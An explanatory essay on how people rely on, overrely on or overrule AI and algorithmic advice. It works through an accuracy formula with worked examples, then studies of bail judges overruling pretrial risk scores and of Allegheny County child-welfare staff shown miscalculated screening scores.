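# How human trust, overreliance and overruling add uncertainty to AI-assisted decisions

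## How an AI output becomes a human decision

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives advice and a person makes the decision. For example, software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and a judge decides about bail. A program marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray, and a radiologist decides what to write in the report. Institutions often prefer this to full automation because it keeps a person in control and they expect that person to catch the system's mistakes. Psychologists were studying this arrangement long before the current generation of AI, when the advice came from cockpit instruments and statistical formulas.

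In many experiments, people with AI advice did worse than the AI would have done alone (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*). The usual reason, according to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023), is that people often cannot tell whether a recommendation is correct, so they follow some wrong advice and reject some right advice.

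A person reads an AI output before it affects the outcome, which creates two kinds of uncertainty. *Model uncertainty* is not knowing whether a given output is correct. *Response uncertainty* is not knowing what the person who receives the output will do with it. A developer can reduce model uncertainty by testing the model, but those tests do not reduce response uncertainty.

### The four outcomes, and the words for them

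In the simplest kind of task, a question has two possible answers and the AI system recommends one. The person either follows the recommendation or *overrules* it, meaning they decide against it (many studies call this overriding). The recommendation can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Correct decision | Wrong decision: overreliance |
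| **The person overrules it** | Wrong decision: under-reliance | Correct decision |

*Reliance* is acting on AI advice. *Overreliance* is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. *Appropriate reliance* is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

Reliance is behaviour, whereas *trust* is an attitude towards the adviser. Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A clerk with forty files and one hour left may follow a tool that she distrusts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that people's ratings of their own trust do not show whether they rely on the right advice.

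*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite available evidence against it. The idea developed in aviation research on pilots who followed automated cockpit aids when other instruments contradicted them. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015).

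In one of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and forecast how well real past applicants had gone on to do. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Across the five studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake.

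*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite preference, for algorithmic over human judgment, but noted earlier work in which people took a friend's recommendation of a book, film or joke over a computer's. With evidence on both sides, *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) replaces the labels "aversion" and "appreciation" with "algorithm discretion", meaning each person's own imperfect pattern of accepting and rejecting advice. That seems a safer starting point than assuming either preference.

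Real advice is seldom a bare yes or no, and its wording can make it sound more or less certain. A *confident error* is a wrong output worded as if it were certain. A *partly right output* mixes correct and incorrect parts, so a reader does badly by either accepting or rejecting all of it. *Calibration* is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers at 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. *Abstention* means that an AI system declines to advise on some cases, leaving the person to decide those alone. Over time, reliance can turn into *dependence*, which leaves a person less able or less willing to do the task unaided.

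### How accurate the final decision is

Let *p* be the model's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right. A person's *follow rates* are *a*, the share of right recommendations they follow, and *b*, the share of wrong recommendations they follow. Appropriate reliance means a high *a* and a low *b*.

Schoeffer and colleagues count final accuracy as the share of cases in which the person follows right advice plus the share in which the person overrules wrong advice. Right advice turns up in a share *p* of cases, and the person follows *a* of it, which makes *pa*. Wrong advice turns up in the remaining 1 − *p*, and the person overrules 1 − *b* of it. So:

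final accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

Multiplying out and collecting everything that contains *p* gives the same quantity in another form:

final accuracy = (1 − *b*) + *p*(*a* + *b* − 1)

This form is useful to anyone considering buying a better model. If *a* and *b* stay the same, each extra percentage point of model accuracy adds only *a* + *b* − 1 percentage points to decision accuracy.

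Three hypothetical readers illustrate this. The first always follows the advice (*a* = *b* = 1). The second follows it at random half the time (*a* = *b* = 0.5). The third is skilled at overruling and follows 95% of right advice but only 30% of wrong advice (*a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.3).

| Reader | *a* + *b* − 1 | Final accuracy at *p* = 0.85 | At *p* = 0.90 | At *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 1 | 85% | 90% | 95% |
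| Follows at random | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Skilled overruler | 0.25 | 91.25% | 92.5% | 93.75% |

When a model improves by ten points, decisions improve by ten points for someone who always follows it, by two and a half for someone who overrules it skillfully, and not at all for someone who follows it at random.

The difference *a* − *b* measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong. It is 1 for a perfect reader, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and 0 for a random one. The quantity *a* + *b* − 1 does not measure this skill. It is zero for both readers, in the perfect reader's case because someone who already catches every error has nothing to gain from a model that makes fewer. It can even be negative for someone who rejects most advice regardless of its quality. With *a* = *b* = 0.3, such a person makes 34% of decisions correctly when the model is 90% accurate but only 32% when it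 is 95% accurate, because more of the advice they reject is right.

In the skilled overruler's row, the person beats the model at *p* = 0.85 and *p* = 0.90 but does worse than the model at *p* = 0.95 (93.75% against 95%), even though the person's follow rates are the same. A human reader improves on the model only if the errors they catch, (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*), outnumber the correct recommendations they overrule, *p*(1 − *a*). As the model gets more accurate, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to overrule by mistake. For these follow rates, the person stops improving on the model at a model accuracy of about 93%.

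The formula is simplified in two ways. With three or more possible answers, someone who overrules a wrong recommendation may still pick another wrong one, so the term for overruled errors is too high. The formula also treats *a* and *b* as fixed, but they probably change when the model changes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people quickly came to over-rely on automation that performed well and under-relied on automation of low reliability. Upgrading the model can so change all three numbers at once, and the formula alone can't predict their new values.

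### How much of the uncertainty comes from the reader

Suppose an organisation is about to introduce an advisory system and wants to know how accurate the resulting decisions will be. It doesn't know the model's accuracy on its own cases, *p*, which is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95. It also doesn't know whether a given reader always follows the advice, follows it at random or overrules it skilfully. These three types are equally likely, and a reader's type is independent of the model's accuracy. Which of these two unknowns matters more?

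The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, answers the question. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. The law splits the total into the variance *between* the types' averages and the average variance *within* the types:

Var(accuracy) = Var(average accuracy of each type) + average of Var(accuracy within each type)

Within a type, only the model's accuracy can vary, so the split separates the two sources.

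Not knowing the type of user accounts for about 98% of the variance in final accuracy. Average accuracy is 90% for the person who always follows the AI, 50% for the random follower and 92.5% for the skilled overruler. These averages lie 12.5 points above, 27.5 below and 15 above their mean of 77.5%, and the squares of those distances average about 379. Within each type, accuracy moves by 5 points either way for the person who always follows, not at all for the random follower and by 1.25 points for the skilled overruler. The squares of these movements are 25, 0 and about 1.6, which average about 9 and bring the total variance to about 388.

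Learning the reader's type would remove about 98% of the variance for the organisation, while learning the model's exact accuracy without knowing the reader would remove about 1%. Removing the small remainder requires knowing both, because the model's accuracy matters a good deal to some readers and not at all to others.

The 98% depends on the numbers chosen, especially the random follower's average, which is far below the others. If that type is removed, leaving an equal mix of people who always follow and skilled overrulers, the averages are 90% and 92.5%. The variance between the types is then only about 1.6, while the average variance within them is about 13.3. The model now accounts for about 89% of the total variance, and the organisation would do better to test the software than to study its staff. Increasing the uncertainty about the model has much less effect than changing the mix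 of people. With all three types present and *p* equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.0, the model's share is still only about 9%.

These figures describe accuracy over many cases. Chance matters much more in a single case, because even a known reader using a known model will sometimes get a bad recommendation and sometimes fail to notice it. With the original three types, this kind of chance accounts for more than three quarters of the variance of a single decision.

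Only observation can show whether a real workplace resembles the mix with random followers or the mix without them. Real people also don't come in three types, and even members of one profession, such as bail judges, can treat the same risk score differently.

### Why a benchmark does not contain the follow rates

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers on which developers score a model. The score is an estimate of *p*, but the results can't be used to work out *a* or *b*, because nobody reads the model's answers and then has to act on them.

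We also can't infer the follow rates from the benchmark score. Two models could both be right 90% of the time, but one might make absurd errors and the other plausible ones. Readers will reject most of the absurd errors and accept many of the plausible ones, so *b* will differ between the models even though their scores are the same.

How often people follow an AI's advice also depends on who is reading it. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a person's response as a probability of accepting contrary advice that varies from case to case. Their method estimates this probability from the person's record of accepting and rejecting advice, so that the system can adapt what it recommends. Earlier research that they draw on found that a person's confidence before the advice arrives is a good predictor of the response. Confident people accept less contrary advice, whatever they think of the AI. That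 confidence is rarely well calibrated, so people don't reliably reject contrary advice when they are right. Wolczynski and colleagues tested their method on simulated people, which shows that it can use such a pattern once it is known, but not that the pattern can be obtained from busy professionals.

To measure *b* directly, researchers have to show people advice that the researchers know is wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study in which 121 people recruited online decided on loan applications with an AI recommendation. The underlying model was 85% accurate, but the researchers picked 12 test cases in which the recommendation was right eight times and wrong four times, so that participants would see enough errors to show how they responded to them. Even so, each person's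 *b* rests on four decisions, so a reliable estimate requires many participants or many cases. That estimate would still apply only to lay people judging loans.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one. There is little reason to expect hospital staff to follow AI advice at the same rate as online participants.

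Studies also measure reliance differently, which affects comparisons between them. Much research uses what *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Commonly, the judge answers alone, sees the advice and then answers again. Researchers can then record how often people switch to the AI's answer or, for numerical estimates, how far they move towards it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) computes overreliance and under-reliance only from cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) justifies such a restriction on the grounds that nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence when the first answer already matched it.

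The difference can be large. Imagine that a person receives ten wrong recommendations. In six cases she had already made the same mistake and keeps her answer. In the other four she had the right answer, but she switches to the AI's answer once. She ends up following seven of the ten wrong recommendations, so *b* is 0.7. If only the four disagreements are counted, she followed the AI in one of them, a rate of 0.25. The accuracy formula uses 0.7 because a wrong decision is wrong whether or not the AI caused it. A researcher studying how much the AI changed her decisions would use 0.25.

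Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many workplaces nobody decides independently before the AI is involved, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it.

### Why a high follow rate does not show overreliance

Field records often contain only the overall rate at which people followed the system's advice. This rate is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, where *p* is the share of advice that is right, *a* is the rate at which people follow right advice, and *b* is the rate at which they follow wrong advice. People with very different values of *a* and *b* can have the same overall follow rate.

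With a 90% accurate model, the skilled overruler follows 88.5% of recommendations and gets 92.5% of decisions right. Someone who follows the same share of recommendations, chosen at random, gets 80.8% right, but an auditor who sees only the follow rate cannot tell the two apart.

Jakubik and colleagues work out how wide the gap can be. If the AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases, final accuracy can lie anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on whether the overrules fall on right advice or on wrong advice. The range shrinks as people follow more. At a follow rate of 90% it runs from 56.7% to 76.7%, since ten overrules in a hundred cases can shift the result by ten points at most. (The paper prints 43.3% to 77.7% for this case, which does not fit its own definitions.)

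A high follow rate may be the best a person can do. For someone who can't tell right advice from wrong, *a* and *b* are equal, and every overrule is a guess. Schoeffer et al. observe in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that if the model is right more often than not, following more of its advice raises expected accuracy, even if the person gets no better at telling right advice from wrong. Such a person would therefore do best to follow all of it. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations in AI-assisted decisions, accepts this for the extreme case in which the automation far outperforms the person. But someone who follows all the advice also follows the wrong advice, and so by the ordinary definition overrelies each time the model errs.

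Guo and colleagues regard this as a fault in the definition and show that it leads researchers into contradictions. In a made-up case, an AI gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. A reader follows 855 of the right ones and overrules 45, then follows 80 of the 100 wrong ones and overrules 20. Of the reader's 125 wrong decisions, 80 come from following bad advice, which suggests overreliance. But the reader is right 87.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI, and only 20 of the reader's 65 overrules are correct. Advising this reader to overrule more often, without helping them judge when to do it, would lead to more wrong decisions.

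Guo and colleagues instead compare the person using the AI with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define the *reliance level* as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The rational decision-maker's level is the appropriate one, and overreliance means exceeding it. A real person's shortfall from this ideal has two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, while *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases, given how often the person follows it. Both are measured in terms of the payoff at stake. For example, if neither the person nor the AI knows anything about the answer, every reliance level does equally badly, so the person's level causes no loss.

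This approach requires more data than most organisations keep. Someone has to record the person's own answer before the advice, the advice, the final decision and the correct answer. Counting the cases where people followed wrong advice requires less data and is still the usual measure. It gives *b* correctly, but it can't show whether the person had any way of doing better.

The remedy depends on which mistake people make. If they misjudge how often the AI is right, Guo and colleagues suggest that telling them its accuracy on cases outside its training data may help. If they know its accuracy and still follow it in the wrong cases, they may need better incentives, a clearer display of the information or an interface that makes them think before they answer.

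## Bail judges who overrule a risk score

After the police arrest someone in the United States, a judge decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. In many courts the judge first sees a *pretrial risk score*, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest before the case ends. Researchers call either event *pretrial misconduct*. The score often comes with a recommendation, which the judge can overrule.

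Many of these tools are simple checklists. The version Kentucky used from March 2011 to mid-2013 had twelve yes-or-no questions. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reproduces the points, which include seven if the defendant already had a case pending, two for earlier misdemeanour convictions and one for being on probation or parole after a felony. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

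Such scores predict moderately well. The usual measure is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a defendant who goes on to commit misconduct has a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. These values leave plenty of room for a judge to improve on the score by using information it doesn't include.

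Bail cases are a good test of whether judges know something that the risk score leaves out, because courts record the score, the judge's decision and what the defendant did next. But nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### How to compare a judge with a score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new arrests. The report recommended detention if the new-arrest score was 6, which it did in about 16% of cases. Otherwise it recommended release, usually with regular check-ins. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, a description of the charges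 and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Judges generally decided from this report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

The judges overruled 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those whom it recommended releasing. (Angelova and colleagues count people who stayed in jail because they did not pay bail as detained.)

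A judge may agree with a risk score's ranking of defendants and still overrule its recommendations because she wants to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers intended. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they compare her choices with the 80 defendants the algorithm ranks as safest. If she released exactly those 80, her misconduct rate and the algorithm's would be identical, however often she had overruled the official recommendation. If she jailed ten of them and released ten people with higher scores instead, the result depends on whether the ten she released behaved better than the ten she jailed would have.

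But those ten were in jail, so they could not miss a court date. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision under study determines which outcomes researchers can observe.

Researchers can get around this problem because judges work rotating shifts, so it is more or less a matter of chance which judge hears a defendant arrested at a given time and place. Each judge therefore gets, on average, the same mix of people, and researchers can use a lenient judge's results to learn about the kind of defendant a strict judge jails.

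Angelova and colleagues estimate what share of defendants with scores at or below a given cut-off would commit misconduct if judges released them all. If a judge releases nearly all of that group, they can use the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. Otherwise, they plot each judge's release rate within the group against the misconduct rate among those released, fit a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% for defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

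They then repeat the exercise for cut-offs that correspond to release rates from just under 70% up to 100%. This gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate that the judges used. For each judge the quantity of interest is

judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A positive number means the judge's overruling made decisions less accurate. The last step is to estimate the share of judges on each side of zero. The estimate corrects for chance, because a judge with little more than a hundred cases can easily look better or worse than she is.

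The findings depend heavily on the random assignment. Without it, a researcher could only set bounds on the answer by assuming that the jailed defendants would all have behaved well if released, or all badly. When Angelova and colleagues did this, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

### Most judges did worse than the score

Overruling the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average misconduct rate, compared with following it at the judges' own release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and repeat both figures in the *Review of Economic Studies* version. Following the algorithm at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year.

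They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than someone choosing at random whom to release. This result is more startling but less secure. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them. It also depends heavily on the estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if everybody had been released. That estimate can be right only if jailed defendants were less risky than released ones, who committed misconduct 15.9% of the time. Since 83% of defendants were released, it implies a rate of about 9% for those in jail. Angelova and colleagues also report a different way of extending the line, which gives 13.5% instead of 14.7%. The implied rate for jailed defendants then drops to about 2%, which is hard to believe because that group had far more than its share of high scorers.

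The comparison with the algorithm needs less guesswork because at least one judge generally released everyone among defendants with low scores, so Angelova and colleagues didn't have to extend the line far. When they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The differences between judges also lasted, which luck alone would not explain. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and used the first to predict the second. Judges whose earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's were, on average, 0.69 points above it in their later cases.

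### What the better judges did differently

To look for causes, Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into two groups. The low-skill group contains judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and the high-skill group contains everyone else. This definition of high skill is generous, since it would include a judge with an 80% probability of doing worse. Even so, misconduct was 1.5 points below the algorithm's rate in the high-skill group and 3.5 points above it in the low-skill group.

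The high-skill judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the other group, at the same points on the risk scale, and for defendants who looked alike on everything the algorithm takes into account. The two groups also did not differ in years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation or whether they had a law degree. The only characteristic that distinguished the groups was a previous police career, which made a judge about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, although that estimate is imprecise.

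The high-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, then estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the judges had always decided as the model predicted. The rate was almost the same for both groups, and slightly above the algorithm's. Whatever led judges to depart from their predicted decisions in particular cases improved the high-skill judges' results and made the low-skill judges' results worse.

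In the court records, low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict it. At the same risk score, low-skill judges set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often. High-skill judges more often ordered drug and alcohol conditions or supervision. In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the high-skill judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic facts such as race.

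Bail conditions such as treatment or supervision may themselves lower a defendant's risk. If so, some of the high-skill judges' advantage comes from reducing risk rather than predicting it better. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to train the other judges to make better predictions, though not to a court that only wants less misconduct.

Low-skill judges also reacted more strongly to alarming cases. Angelova and colleagues studied how judges behaved after hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Such a case provides very little information about the next defendant, yet low-skill judges' release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the following four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the extra detentions were mainly of defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing,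 and misconduct among those released did not measurably decrease. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift. A judge's rate of following the advice can evidently change within a few weeks.

### Whether the judges were aiming at something else

Judges may lawfully weigh things the algorithm ignores, so a judge who seems to do badly at preventing misconduct may be doing well at something else.

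Judges in this city may consider facts outside the score, and any improvement in outcomes counts fully in their favor, because the method compares outcomes regardless of how the judge reached the decision. But the law limits the purposes for which judges may use those facts. They may consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, and the court tells them so explicitly.

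Within that purpose, a judge could still reasonably care more about violence than about missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues reran the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests and only violent arrests, and got similar results each time. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. But the weights use the lowest available cost for each kind of offence, so a murder counts only as an assault, and the analysis would undervalue a judge's skill at identifying the few defendants who would kill.

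Angelova and colleagues also tested whether judges were trading accuracy for racial fairness. They measured the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of the judges produced a smaller gap than the algorithm, but they tended to be the more accurate judges, so the low-skill group wasn't making that trade.

That leaves purposes the law forbids, such as leniency towards the young. If low-skill judges were favouring some type of defendant, they should look better when compared with the algorithm only on defendants of that type. Angelova and colleagues divided the cases by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and in every subgroup at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

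These checks can't detect a purpose that cuts across the subgroups. A judge who releases parents because nobody else can look after their children would still look like a poor predictor. Angelova and colleagues concede that such a judge would fall short of her legal mandate but might not misjudge anyone's risk. The objection therefore still applies to this court, though with less force. It is much stronger in settings such as sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims at once, so a similar gap between judge and algorithm would prove little.

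### When the advice changes and the score does not

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city received the score and the recommendation together, so it is impossible to tell which one they were responding to. In Kentucky, a new law happened to separate the two. Before June 2011, a pretrial officer would telephone the judge, describe the case and perhaps mention whether the defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. The law then recommended that judges set no cash bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, while the score was still calculated the same way.

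Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to isolate the effect of the recommendation. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without cash bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no comparable change for high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Judges already knew the risk levels on which the recommendations were based, so the rise suggests that the recommendations did more than pass on information.

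Part of the rise may have come from judges who were new to the score, because the law also required them to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To estimate how common this was, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Judges had apparently already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the rest, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased decisions without cash bail by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk line.

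Albright argues that the law had this effect because it changed who gets the blame. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can show that a person she jailed would have behaved. Once the legislature had recommended release, a judge could say that she had followed the recommendation. The results fit this account, but judges may also have followed the recommendation because they now had to give a reason for departing from it. A couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough, but people often go along with a default to avoid even a small nuisance.

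Elections provide some further evidence that blame matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards they returned to their usual practice. Misconduct rates barely changed, so following more of the advice did not noticeably improve results. The minor inconvenience of telephoning cannot explain this pattern, because the procedure for overruling is presumably the same before and after an election.

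Kentucky's recommendation was identical for everyone with the same score, but Albright (2024), in an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the gap in release without cash bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores grew after the law. The main reason was that judges with more Black defendants in their caseloads were less likely to respond to the recommendation. Suppose one judge grants 20 more such releases per hundred cases after the law and another grants only five more. If most white defendants appear before the first judge and most Black defendants before the second, the statewide gap widens even if neither judge treats the two races differently. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political cover.

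### A trial in which the score made little difference

The Kentucky evidence comes from comparing judges before and after a law, whereas researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. In even-numbered cases, court staff gave the judge a printout of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score, together with a recommendation, while in odd-numbered cases the judge decided without the printout.

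In the first 1,891 cases, the printout made almost no difference to the judge's decisions overall. The judge released 705 of 948 defendants on a signature, without cash bail, when the score was available, and 705 of 943 when it wasn't. There were some signs that the printout led to milder decisions for women and harsher ones for men with high scores, and that these effects offset each other in the average, but Imai and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

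Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used the same trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* to test whether the printout made decisions more accurate. The printout increased the judge's agreement with the recommendations by about 5.6 points, although the judge still went against them in roughly 30% of cases. The rate of wrong decisions did not change. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that results would have been worse if the recommendations had taken effect with no judge involved. The tool alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have committed no crime if released.

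This is consistent with the finding that 90% of judges in the other city did worse than their algorithm, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm exactly as lenient as each judge and then compared how well the two picked out risky defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A score can rank people quite well and still come with a recommendation for too much cash bail, and overruling such a recommendation is often right.

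The judge in Dane County also had more information. Every file included a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and a defence lawyer sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the community. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from the report alone before speaking to anyone. Overruling may work better when the judge has heard a good reason to overrule, but the tools and people also differed between the two places, so nobody can say how much of the contrast the extra information explains.

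### What the score's accuracy left open

Someone forecasting the effect of the mid-Atlantic city's tool before any judge had used it would naturally ask for a validation study showing how well the score predicted misconduct among past defendants. A more ambitious forecaster might also ask whether a better model was available.

Angelova and colleagues built a machine-learning model using the same inputs as the checklist. It lowered misconduct by an average of 0.4 points at the same release rates, while judges' overruling raised it by 2.4 points. Misconduct was also 6.6 points higher among defendants released by a judge at the 90th percentile for misconduct than by one at the 10th, although some of that gap is sampling noise. In this court, uncertainty about how judges would respond to the score mattered more than the choice between a checklist and a machine-learning model.

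A forecast based on the score's accuracy would have wrongly predicted that Kentucky's law would have no effect, because the score was as accurate the day after the law as the day before.

The forecaster also could not have borrowed the missing numbers from another court with much confidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A forecast based on that conclusion would have been about right for Dane County but wrong for Kentucky. An average can mislead even within one courthouse. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) matched similar bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate decided matched cases the same way 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, close to what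 coin flips would give.

Observing the particular judges would have helped, because their early records in the mid-Atlantic city predicted their later ones. But those records exist only once the tool is in use, and interpreting them correctly required tens of thousands of cases and a court that happened to assign its judges by rota.

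## Child-welfare staff who were shown wrong scores

The bail studies compare judges with scores that, as far as anyone reports, the software calculated as intended, so they don't show whether a person would notice a miscalculated score. Researchers can rarely test this on real decisions, because it would be unethical to deliberately give false scores to someone deciding about a child's safety. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, a software fault gave child-welfare staff wrong scores while they were making real decisions.

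### How the hotline used the score

People in the county, which includes Pittsburgh, can call a hotline if they suspect child abuse or neglect. A call worker then either *screens in* the report, which sends a social worker to the family, or *screens it out*. Since August 2016, the worker has also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the first version used county records about everyone connected with the report, including records on earlier child-welfare cases, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health. One model estimated the chance that the county would place a child outside the home, and a second estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. The software turned each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score that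 any child in the report received from either model.

If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen also displayed the label "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the worker could still screen out the report with a supervisor's approval. The label depended only on the placement score, so a family could score 20 for the risk of another report and have no label.

### What went wrong

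Some of the database queries that supplied the live tool wrongly returned zero. For example, a parent with three earlier cases might be entered as having none. Most of the scores that staff saw were still correct or nearly correct, but a small error could add or remove the label by moving a placement score between 17 and 18.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the *shown score* with the *correct score*, which the model would have produced from the right inputs. A score could be correct in this sense and still not reflect whether the child was really in danger. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, such as those alleging sexual abuse, and reports about families already under investigation, because staff had no choice to make about them. That left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that begins well before the tool was in use.

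### How often staff followed a wrong label

The tool changed which reports staff screened in for investigation, and their choices matched the scores more closely than before. The share they screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many reports as it has the resources for.

| Reports | Share that staff screened in |
|---|---|
| Label shown, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
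| Label shown by mistake | 57% |
| Label deserved, whether or not the screen showed it | 71% |
| Label would have been deserved, before the tool existed | 58% |

The 66% in the first row includes wrong labels, so the follow rate for right labels must be higher. Among reports that deserved the label, the share screened in hardly varied with the score shown, so it was probably about 71% for those that also displayed the label. That makes *a* about 71% and *b* 57%, a difference of 14 points. Staff did distinguish right labels from wrong ones, but much less sharply than the hypothetical skilled overruler, for whom the difference is 65 points.

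The 57% is also not a rate of mistakes. Staff were screening in nearly half of all reports anyway, and a family whose correct score was 17 may well have needed a visit. The label measured one kind of risk, and the county didn't expect staff to follow it every time.

Staff did best when the shown score was too low. Among reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. This appears to have been good judgment, because among the families visited, the agency accepted for services more than half of those with underestimated scores and 15% of the others in the same range.

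When the displayed score was too high, staff mostly treated the family like others with the same displayed score. They clearly discounted the score only at the top of the scale. Perhaps staff can more easily find a worrying record that the score doesn't reflect than realise that nothing supports a high score. They may also have feared missing an abused child more than making an unnecessary visit.

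### Whether staff caught the errors or just ignored the score

A worker who never looked at the score would also have screened in more of the families whose scores were too low, because those families had more worrying records. The figures therefore show that staff had their own sources of information, but not that anyone looked at a score and thought it was wrong.

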